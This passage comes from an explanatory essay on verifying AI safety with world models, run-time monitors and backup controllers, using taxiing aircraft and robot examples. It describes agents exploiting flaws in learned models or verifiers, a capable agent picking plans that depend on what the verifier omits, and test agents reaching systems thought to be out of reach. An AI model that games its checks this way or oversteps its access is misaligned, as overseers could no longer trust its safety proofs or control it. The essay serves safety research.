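The game also gave the method an advantage it might not have in the real world, because the true list was always among the 1,024. The theorem likewise requires *P* to be greater than zero, so it doesn't apply if every theory leaves out the cat. Even if *P* is positive, the builder has to know roughly how large *P* is in order to choose *α*.

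Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, the weights can still concentrate on the theories closest to it if the data are independent. But a theory may predict ordinary deliveries well and still be wrong about rare accidents. The researchers hope that future bounds will need only partial theories, such as the cautious accounts people give of what might go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

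### What LawZero has added

Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict what will happen without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that would block another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is above a threshold.

The paper acknowledges that the estimate becomes undefined if the system gives a scenario a probability of effectively zero. For example, if cats in kitchens are impossible under the model, it can't be used to estimate what happens when the robot meets one. The paper suggests that the guardrail reject questions about such scenarios, especially if harm could result. This precaution is sensible, but it works only if someone asks about the scenario.

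A longer safety argument followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether training could accidentally produce a predictor that conceals dangers in a coordinated way. They prove that

*chance of a dangerous predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*.

All the predictors that training might start from are grouped by their score on the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

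The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which few predictors would produce by chance. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible but theoretical, and the strength of the guarantee depends on how small the two numbers actually are.

The theorem addresses the predictor's honesty, not errors in its world model. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that safety is relative to the Bayesian posterior, meaning the weights that exact Bayesian inference would give. Their guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. They write that their theorems also do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers. The posterior therefore has the same role in their guarantee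 as the generator has in the runway proof (this comparison is an inference).

### How much slack a task leaves

The compounding formula is based on how often a model is wrong. In a control task, the size of the errors can matter more, because the controller keeps correcting the vehicle's course.

The taxiing aircraft's steering formula shows how much error this can absorb. Suppose the network always misreads the position by 2 metres and the heading by 5 degrees, with both errors pushing the aircraft the same way. The aircraft drifts sideways until the formula no longer tells it to turn, which happens at a distance of

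(0.74 × 2 + 0.44 × 5) / 0.74 ≈ 5 metres

from the centreline. It then stays there, 5 metres from the edge of the runway. The readings are wrong at every step, so the compounding formula with *ε* equal to 1 would guarantee nothing, but an aircraft that starts on the centreline never leaves the runway. (This calculation relies on the simplified motion equations and small angles.)

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) uses this slack by finding how much error the proof can tolerate before measuring how much there is. For each true state, the method learns from data what the network typically perceives. It then builds a set of possible readings around that value, adjusting the set's size and shape so that the controller stays safe for every reading in it. Finally, it tests how well the sets match the network's actual readings.

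A proof can tolerate less model error near the edge of the runway, where an aircraft may have no time to turn. The verifier's rounding also reduces this tolerance. In the taxi study, it left the result inconclusive for cells that may well be safe.

Open-ended tasks often have no equivalent of steering back to the centreline. If an AI assistant sends a signing key to a stranger, no later message can take it back. A pathogen that leaves a laboratory may spread whatever the laboratory does next. For steps like these, keeping each error small helps little, because one error can be enough to cause irreversible harm. Builders have to rely on making errors extremely rare, and they have fewer measurements for working out a narrow error range.

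Designers can help a proof tolerate more model error by making the system's actions reversible, slow or small. For example, a household robot can stop when it feels a bowl tilt, and a company can limit an assistant to sending messages that the company can recall. These limits make the system less useful, but they let the proof rely on a less accurate world model.

### Testing with the true theory left out

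The exploding bandit offers an easy way to test whether caution can make up for something missing from the agent's theories. Researchers could add an eleventh feature that affects the rewards but appears in none of those theories, then run the same guardrails again. If some setting of *α* still prevented most explosions and allowed a good reward, pessimism about known theories would give some protection against unknown ones. If explosions became common at every setting that allowed useful actions, the guardrails' safety would depend mostly on the assumption that the agent's theories include the true one.

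For a real system, critics could again choose the test cases, and the builders would report both how often harm exceeded the verifier's limit and how often the verifier refused harmless actions. Both rates are necessary because a verifier could score perfectly on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by approving everything. A verifier for a narrow control task could plausibly keep both rates low. For open-ended tasks, the argument that caution can absorb model error depends on someone keeping both rates low with a single setting chosen before the tests began.

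## Does a capable system seek out the model's errors?

An error rate measured with one controller may not hold for another. Katz and colleagues verified a network from an earlier project that was trained without their generator, so it could not have adapted to the stretches of runway that the generator draws badly. If such a controller steers well on generated pictures, that is some evidence that it would also cope with real pictures the generator cannot produce.

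Suppose builders train thousands of controllers and keep one that passes the proof. They kept it because it did well on generated pictures, so its success there is weaker evidence about other pictures. The proof is still valid, so if every real picture is close enough to a generated one, the controller is safe however the builders found it. But if that premise fails, they have less reason to expect the controller to be safe anyway.

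### Training a controller to pass the proof

Ma and colleagues deliberately train their controllers against the generator. They start with an "anchor" controller, which for the aircraft and the two cars learns to imitate a conventional, hand-tuned one. They then retrain it both to keep performing well, which in these three tasks means matching 30,000 recorded actions, and to let the verifier prove more about it.

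For the second goal, a verification tool calculates the range of positions the vehicle could reach after *K* steps, for every allowed setting of the latent variables. Training then tries to reduce

(|lower limit| + |upper limit|) / (*K* − 1).

Suppose that after 11 steps a car could be anywhere from 0.9 metres left of the lane's centre to 1.1 metres right of it. The formula gives 0.2, and the proof fails because the car must stay within 1 metre of the centre. The tool also shows how each weight in the controller affects both ends of the range, so training can adjust the weights to narrow it. The researchers train more often on starting positions where the range grows quickly. They begin with short runs and lengthen them in stages.

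The resulting controllers had higher proved safety probabilities than those from three other safe training methods. One of the three failed completely on the drone because it has to verify the controller for every possible image. With 2,000 sampled starts and 95 per cent confidence, the proved probability can't exceed about 97 per cent, even if the verifier proves every start safe. This probability applies only to runs of a stated length. The paper gives no value for *ε*, the largest gap it assumes between a camera image and the nearest generated one.

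The verifier can't detect that a controller has adapted to the generator's mistakes, because it uses the same generator the controller was trained on. Finding such adaptation requires testing the controller on images the generator didn't produce. Only the one-tenth-scale car had a real camera, and its 400 photographs were used to adapt a generator first trained on a driving simulator. The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper, from March 2025, reported no test of how closely the generators could match real inputs. The later version includes this test for all four settings, but it doesn't report whether a retrained controller steers differently on a real photograph than on its closest generated match, which would be a sign of adaptation.

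The researchers also ran each controller from 100 random starts for 200 steps, and the controllers still performed well. They describe these runs as simulated, so it is unclear whether the physical car ever drove. If the simulated vehicles saw the simulator's own pictures rather than generated ones, the runs are modest evidence that the controllers did not learn to depend on the generator. The first training goal probably also helps, because it keeps each controller close to one that already drives well.

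However, the generator had no training pictures from near the edge of the runway. The aircraft's pictures came from positions within 10 metres of the centreline, while the safety limit was 12.5 metres. For the simulated car, the figures were 0.8 metres and 1 metre. Between those distances, both the training and the proof depend on how the generator extrapolates.

### How choosing the best plan inflates its score

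Suppose the soup robot can choose between 1,000 equally good plans, each with a real spill risk of 5 per cent. Its world model estimates each risk with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The plan with the lowest estimated risk looks best only because of its error. On average, the model underestimates that plan's risk by about 3.2 percentage points, giving an estimate of about 1.8 per cent.

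If a verifier approves any plan with an estimated risk below 2 per cent, a plan picked at random has about a 1 in 740 chance of passing by mistake. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans passes is 74 per cent. Searching more plans raises the average overrating slowly, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 plans to 4.9 for a million.

Real plans usually differ in quality, which makes choosing by an imperfect model more worthwhile. If the true risks vary as much as the model's errors do, the model underestimates the risk of the best-looking of 1,000 plans by about 2.3 standard deviations, but that plan is also safer than average by the same amount. The robot has therefore chosen well, but its owner shouldn't rely on the estimated risk, because it is too low.

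Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that soup stays in a bowl tipped at one particular angle, and one plan in 10,000 looks perfect because of this error. Someone who checks a single plan will almost never find the error, but a search through 100,000 plans will almost certainly find such a plan and select it.

Search can exploit an error only if the error stays the same from one run to the next. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a common training method, random noise in the reward signal that averages zero does not bias the direction of learning, and its remaining effect shrinks as the number of practice runs grows. A faulty prediction about soup doesn't average out, because the model makes it every time.

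### Agents trained inside learned models

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) defines it as a policy finding transitions that the model gets wrong and using them to earn high scores that do not carry over to the real environment.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) give an early example in *World Models*. They trained a network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent's score was the number of steps it survived. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that kept the imitated monsters from firing at all, a trick that was useless in the real game.

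A simple agent could do this. Its controller was a single linear layer, and the one used in a related car-racing experiment had just 867 parameters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller by generating variants and favouring those that scored well. However, it received the imitation's internal state as an input, which may have made the faults easier to find. To counter the problem, they made the imitation more random, so that tricks relying on one exact prediction worked less often.

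Later researchers turned to ensembles, groups of separately trained models. Where the models disagree, data are probably scarce, and builders can penalise the agent for going there or end the run when it does. An ensemble can't reveal a fault that all its members share. For example, if none of the models had cats in its training data, they will all predict that the stairs are clear even when a cat is there. *Physical AI* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to keep imagined runs short and start each one from a real state, so that errors have less time to build up.

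Exploitation is not always severe. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual scores on a simulated task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. The comparison covered three training runs with ten tests each. The paper tentatively attributes the result to the agent looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Replanning can correct a mistake that leaves the pendulum slightly off course, but not one that can't be undone, such as spilling a bowl of soup.

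*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether builders can avoid the problem altogether. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Suppose the chance of a spill is actually 1.0 per cent on a carpeted route and 1.2 per cent on a marble one, but the model puts the marble route at 0.9 per cent. A robot that relies on the model will take the marble route.

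The main theorem covers any set of policies that an agent can vary continuously, for instance by slightly changing how often it takes each action. Unless a model rates all the policies equally or ranks them exactly as reality does, it puts at least one pair in the wrong order. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The paper also found no general guarantee against such errors for a short, fixed list of policies.

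The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, since the two policies may differ by a negligible amount and training may never find them. The paper therefore also considers only larger mistakes, where the model prefers one policy by more than *ε* and reality prefers the other by more than *ε*. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no such mistake can occur if the agent plans no further ahead than

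*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)]

steps. Here *δ* is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, over all states and actions. (The formula measures planning distance by how steeply the agent discounts later rewards.) If *δ* is one in 10,000 and *ε* is 1, the full reward for one step, then *H* is 101 steps. Cutting *δ* to a quarter of that only about doubles the distance, to 201.

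Because *δ* is the largest error anywhere, a single omission can ruin the guarantee. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, *δ* is 1 and *H* falls to 2 steps. The actual harm may be much smaller if the agent never reaches that state, but training the agent to maximise its predicted score may lead it there.

### Keeping the verifier separate from the agent

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would separate the system that acts from the process that checks it. In Dalrymple's gatekeeper plan, for example, the AI systems that train the controller neither write the world model nor check the proof. This prevents a controller from editing its own test, but builders also need to keep the controller and the checking process from sharing the same errors.

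Suppose a second world model estimates the risk of the winning plan from the 1,000. Its estimate is right on average if its errors are independent of the first model's, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it still overrates the plan by about 1.6 standard deviations. Models trained on the same data may well make many of the same mistakes. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues warn of such shared failures in systems where the evaluator uses the same data or internal representations as the part that acts. They argue that the value of a model-based test as evidence depends partly on the evaluator's independence.

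Builders can also lose this independence by reusing the second model. If they revise a controller every time the second model rejects it, they also select for controllers that pass because of that model's errors. They would have to report every failed attempt, since a pass on the first try is much stronger evidence than a pass on the thousandth. *Physical AI* recommends independent physical evaluation and fresh real data, which at least provide evidence from outside the models.

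Without such evidence, a proof may increase confidence in a dangerous plan. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. The paper focuses mainly on attackers who corrupt data or sensors, but training against a faulty model could produce the same illusion without an attacker.

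### Proving safety under many models

A more thorough answer is to prove a plan safe under every model in a set, at the cost in caution that sets of models bring. If the set includes the true model, then

*real risk of a plan ≤ highest risk under any model in the set ≤ r,*

where *r* is the limit the verifier has proved. This holds for every approved plan, so it doesn't matter how many plans the agent searched or how cleverly it chose between them. If the set allows every degree of grip, for example, the robot can't gain approval by relying on a grippy floor.

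The first inequality fails if every model in the set has the same omission. Suppose none of the models includes cats. An older robot takes the lift and meets a cat on one delivery in 1,000. A new robot, trained for speed, takes the stairs, which are faster and provably safe under every model in the set. But a cat sleeps on the stairs, and the new robot meets it on one delivery in five.

The chance of an accident is still at most the chance of meeting something outside the models, but that chance has risen from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent, and nothing in the old robot's record indicated that it would. Leaving the cat out of the models also helped to make the stairs attractive. If the models had included it, the robot would have had to climb slowly, and the lift might have been faster.

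A verifier can greatly reduce the danger and still leave this kind of error. Suppose a search finds 10,000 fast plans. The verifier rejects 9,900 that are dangerous for reasons the models include. It approves the other 100, of which 90 are safe and 10 would hit a cat. The share of dangerous plans has fallen from 99.1 to 10 per cent, but all those that remain were approved because of something the models omit. Searching for more fast plans won't reduce that 10 per cent, because the verifier can't distinguish these plans from the safe ones.

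### Limiting what the agent knows

Builders could also hide the verifier's world model from the agent, which would make it harder for the agent to work out where the model's predictions are wrong. They could go further and give the agent no feedback from the verifier during training, but this would rule out Ma and colleagues' method, which trains directly on the verifier's limits.

Merely keeping the model secret offers limited protection if the agent gets many attempts. Each approval or rejection reveals something about the model, and the fireball game shows that an agent can exploit a fault by trial and error without explicitly knowing about it. Restrictions on access can also fail. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached real systems that their evaluators had assumed were out of reach.

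A more capable agent might not need many attempts. Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a broadly competent agent has learned an accurate model of its environment, so it may know about the cat even if the verifier's model omits it. If the agent could also work out what the verifier's model leaves out, it could choose a plan that depends on the omission. This is an inference, since the theorem does not address verifiers. Whether the agent would choose such a plan depends on its goals. Bengio's proposed predictor has no goals of its own, which removes one reason for it to hide dangers. But the agent whose actions it screens may have goals, and builders could still train that agent to get the predictor's approval.

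The experiments with learned models involve blind search on small tasks, not an agent reasoning about a verifier's mistakes. They show that optimisation can find a model's faults, but not how often it would find one that an independent check would miss, or how quickly the danger grows with the agent's ability.

### Measuring the effect of search

Researchers could measure the effect of selection in a flight simulator. They would leave one known hazard, such as skid marks, out of a generator's training pictures. They would then collect three groups of controllers that all pass a proof:

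- controllers trained without the generator;
- controllers trained against the generator and verified with it;
- controllers trained against the generator but verified with a second one, built from separate data.

Each controller would then taxi in the full simulator, which includes skid marks, and the researchers would count how often it left the runway. Similarly, one of the measures that Liu and colleagues want evaluators to use is how often a model wrongly predicts that behaviour will be safe. The researchers would repeat the experiment, choosing each controller from 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidates.

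If the failure rate stayed the same regardless of the number of candidates searched, selection would add little to the risk from omissions. If it rose with that number, the safety claim for a selected controller would have to depend on how many others its builders had tried. The third group would show whether a separate generator prevents the rise.

For advanced AI, evaluators could reward systems of different abilities for finding plans that a verifier approves but that cause harm in a detailed simulation the verifier's builders had not seen. If stronger systems needed as many attempts as weaker ones, capability would matter less than critics fear. If the number of attempts fell sharply with each new generation of AI, a world model good enough for one generation might not be good enough for the next.

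## Can run-time checks catch what the model left out?

Builders who can't prove in advance that a model leaves nothing out could check during use whether reality still matches it. The proof would then have to hold only while the model fits, and a safer fallback would take over when it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest such checks as an extra layer of protection, and would disable the AI system if there were signs that its world model was inaccurate.

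A run-time monitor, the component that does the checking, doesn't need a list of what the model omits. Someone auditing the soup robot's model has to think of cats to notice that they are missing, but a monitor only has to detect that the stairs don't look as the model predicted.

### Main controller, monitor and backup

Engineers usually divide the work among three components. The main controller does the job well but is hard to verify, often because it is a neural network. The backup controller has a more limited job, such as stopping a vehicle, and is simple enough to verify. The monitor determines when to switch between them.

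For the backup, engineers have to find a set *B* of states from which it can keep the system safe indefinitely. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls this the high assurance region. If the backup for a taxiing aircraft is to brake, *B* contains every state from which the aircraft can stop before the runway's edge. An aircraft one metre from the edge and heading outwards at speed is still on the runway but no longer in *B*. For the monitor, engineers have to prove that

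*the backup always takes control while the system is still in B.*

The main controller then needs no safety proof, provided that the monitor can reliably tell whether the system is about to leave *B*.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the monitor instead checks whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and starts the backup if they don't. The main controller therefore needs its own proof, which covers the scenarios in the world model. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. The backup has a smaller specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. For example, the main controller might have to obey every traffic law, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything. There can be several levels of backup.

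Ammann includes both monitoring and backups in her 2026 thesis for ARIA. The programme's tools would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety. In some applications, a certificate would cover the combined behaviour of a main controller, monitor and backup, because the combination can fail even when each component is sound, for instance if the alarm comes too late for the backup to work. These are plans, and ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity may delay a test on physical equipment.

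A monitor can prevent an accident only if it can observe the departure from the model, it detects that departure in time to avoid harm, and a safe fallback exists.

### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early demonstration on the same kind of task as the runway proof, in which a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon.

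The monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline in three other ways. One added up velocity readings from GPS, one used a conventional program to find the painted line in the camera image, and one added up readings from motion sensors. A selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence, and another component used that estimate to order normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

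Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents the project as demonstrating how such techniques could ensure safe operation. Cofer's slides show individual runs, without detection or false-alarm rates, so they establish that the arrangement can work but not how often it does.

The GPS monitor measured distance from the centreline, the quantity in the safety property, with a sensor that doesn't depend on light, so it didn't have to recognise afternoon light. The program that detected the painted line was less independent because it also used a camera. Worn or obscured markings, a hazard listed in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), could cause errors in both it and the network. The motion sensors were less accurate because they drift. A constant sideways acceleration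 error of 0.01 metres per second squared adds up to a position error of 2 metres in 20 seconds, which is the whole margin in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), a taxiing study with a stricter limit than the runway's edge.

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they largely can, because GPS provides another way to measure position. Many other vision tasks have no simple alternative to a neural network.

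### Recognising unfamiliar images

Without an independent measurement, a monitor has to judge the images themselves or the network's reaction to them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- An operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the range the designers intended.
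- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures four properties of the image, including its brightness and the amount of edges in it, and rejects images with extreme values.
- A model-failure monitor compares the network's internal values with those it had when it found runways correctly in training.

Each run-time check can miss problems that another would catch. The researchers added fog, blur and noise to test images without changing the recorded positions, so the operating-domain monitor could not detect the change. A truck on the runway might leave all four image properties within their normal ranges. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger, since a network may handle a strange image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

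Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by how many dangerous images it rejects, how many it lets through, and how many safe images it rejects. The last figure has to be very low, because at 20 images a second, a monitor that rejects 1 per cent of safe images raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. Engineers could wait for several suspicious images in a row before reacting, but this would delay their reaction.

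Another approach checks whether a network's outputs agree with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) has a network locate several points on the runway, then measures how far they are from matching a single aircraft position. On ordinary images, this measure closely followed its theoretical distribution, so engineers can choose a threshold that gives roughly the false-alarm rate they want. However, the check would miss an error if the misplaced points all matched some other aircraft position.

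Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) give the clearest figures in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*. They trained networks to judge from images whether a vehicle is safe, and tested them on a simulated racing car that is safe while it stays on the track. They also tried adapting a network during use, by making several altered copies of each image, such as rotated or recoloured ones, and adjusting the network to give confident and consistent outputs for all of them.

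| Judge for the racing car | Images | Unsafe images judged safe | Safe images judged unsafe (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 0.42% | 0.5% |
| Original | Shifted | 52.78% | 28% |
| Adapted | Normal | 0.62% | 5% |
| Adapted | Shifted | 7.07% | 26% |

"Shifted" images differ from those in the training data. The last column is calculated from Mao and colleagues' F1 scores, which combine missed dangers and false alarms, and assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe images. The original judge was excellent on familiar images but missed more than half of the dangers on shifted ones, where a monitor matters most. Adaptation removed most of those misses, but by this estimate about a quarter of the safe shifted images still caused a false alarm.

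Mao and colleagues also gave their predictions a statistical guarantee that limits the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the true average, but only relative to the calibration data set. The monitor's guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about coverage, much like that of the proof it is supposed to back up.

### How much time there is

If the taxiing aircraft moves at 5 metres a second with a constant heading error of 30 degrees, it drifts sideways at 5 × sin 30° = 2.5 metres a second. Starting from the centreline, it reaches the runway's edge, 10 metres away, in 4 seconds.

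The alarm has to come sooner than that, because the aircraft needs time to stop. If it keeps its heading while braking, then

*time to start braking = w / (v sin θ) − v / (2a),*

where *w* is the distance to the edge, *v* the speed, *θ* the heading error and *a* the deceleration. With an assumed deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the answer is 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 seconds. A camera takes 55 images in that time, which should be enough for a monitor to wait for several suspicious ones.

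*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* considers an aircraft that taxis at 25 knots, or about 12.9 metres a second, on a wet runway at dusk. With a heading error of 30 degrees, the formula gives a negative number, which means the aircraft would leave the runway before it stopped even if it started braking on the centreline. Braking alone is then not a safe fallback. The backup would also have to steer, which requires a reliable estimate of position. With a heading error of 10 degrees, there would be about 1.3 seconds to start braking.

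Cofer's slow-speed order helps with this by shortening the stopping distance and giving the monitors and the network time to improve their estimates, which also avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Engineers can also train the switching rule. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a trained rule consistently did better than a hand-designed one in a detailed flight simulator. But a learned rule is one more component that may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions.

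A monitor could gain time by predicting danger further ahead, but its predictions become less reliable. Mao and colleagues compared eight predictors for the racing car. The predictors missed between 17 and 29 per cent of the unsafe outcomes when predicting 60 frames ahead, and between 34 and 54 per cent at 180 frames.

### Harm that is hidden or delayed

In an open-ended setting, events may depart from the world model without producing anything unusual for a monitor to detect. For example, a person misled by a chatbot may thank it and leave. The taxi monitors could measure distance from the centreline, but no instrument measures whether advice will do harm. If the monitor relies on the same world model as the proof, it may share that model's mistakes and create the predictive safety illusion that Liu and colleagues describe.

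Wrong probabilities are also hard to detect. Suppose a world model puts the chance of serious harm at one in a million per task, but the true chance is one in 10,000. Every task may match the model's predictions until the first accident, which would happen after 10,000 tasks on average, so a run-time monitor might not detect the error until the harm had occurred.

Delay causes a similar problem even when the harm is eventually obvious. Suppose an AI system sets drug doses for 1,000 new patients a day, and a dangerous side effect takes 30 days to appear. The system will have dosed about 30,000 people by the time the first patient falls ill. Stopping it then protects future patients but may not help those who have already taken the drug.

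Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier because it covers fewer steps. But renewal reduces the risk from omissions only if people have learned something new in the meantime. For example, with weekly renewals, the dosing system would pass verification four times before anyone fell ill.

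These difficulties are inferences from how monitors work, and they don't affect every open-ended task equally. A household robot, for example, can see a cat and feel a bowl tilt. Builders can also delay the irreversible step, such as by giving a new drug to a few patients and waiting a month.

### When stopping does harm

Switching off isn't always safe, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car in motion. They propose using the backup, which has a smaller specification and weaker assumptions. This suits cars because pulling over requires much less knowledge of the world than driving across a city.

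The backup's environment model still has to include whatever triggered the alarm. Fog may block a taxiing aircraft's camera without affecting the GPS and brakes, which the backup could use. But a sudden patch of ice can invalidate both a car's main controller's assumption that the road is dry and the backup's assumption that the brakes will work. Builders could design the backup to assume less grip, but if it can't assume any, it may have no safe action left.

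For some systems, it is hard to say what the backup should do. If the dosing system stops, patients may go without treatment. Doctors could take over, but only if the hospital still employs enough of them and they have kept in practice. A hospital that adopted the system to save money may not want to pay for that. In other cases, such as after a pathogen is released, no controller can restore a safe state.

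We can put the three conditions into one formula. Let *q* be the chance that a run departs from the model, *d* the chance that the monitor catches the departure in time, and *b* the chance that the backup then fails. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm in a run, and *s* the chance that an unnecessary stop does harm. If the proof holds whenever the model fits, then

*chance of harm ≤ q(1 − d) + qdb + fs.*

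Suppose 1 per cent of runs depart from the model, the monitor catches 90 per cent of those departures, and the backup fails 2 per cent of the time. Suppose also that 5 per cent of runs have a false alarm and that one unnecessary stop in a thousand does harm. The bound is then about 0.12 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without a monitor. The original racing-car judge caught only 47 per cent of dangers on shifted images. If the monitor catches the same share of departures, the bound rises to about 0.54 per cent. If one unnecessary stop in 20 does harm, false alarms alone contribute 0.25 percentage points to the bound.

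Run-time checks can therefore reduce the risk substantially without a proof of coverage. But to quantify the remaining risk, a builder has to know *d* for departures that nobody has anticipated, and a test on fog and blur may provide little information about those.

### Testing monitors on hidden departures

A fair test would keep the departures from the model secret from the people who build the monitor. For a taxiing aircraft, one team would build the model, monitor and backup, and another would introduce faults in a simulator, such as worn markings, glare, GPS errors or a sticking wheel. They would count how often the monitor raised the alarm in time for the aircraft to stop safely, how often the backup succeeded, and how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. If the system handled 300 independent departures without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would be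 1 per cent for the kinds of departure the second team chose.

To test run-time checks for advanced AI, critics could plant hidden, delayed and irreversible effects in a detailed simulation of a hospital or a company. The monitor would receive only the data that a real one would have. If it caught nearly all of the effects while someone could still prevent serious harm, and rarely stopped useful work, builders could rely much less on proving in advance that the world model covers everything important. If it caught sudden, visible departures from the model but missed slow or hidden ones, run-time checks would remain useful for vehicles and machines, but a safety case for open-ended AI would still depend on the model having left nothing important out.
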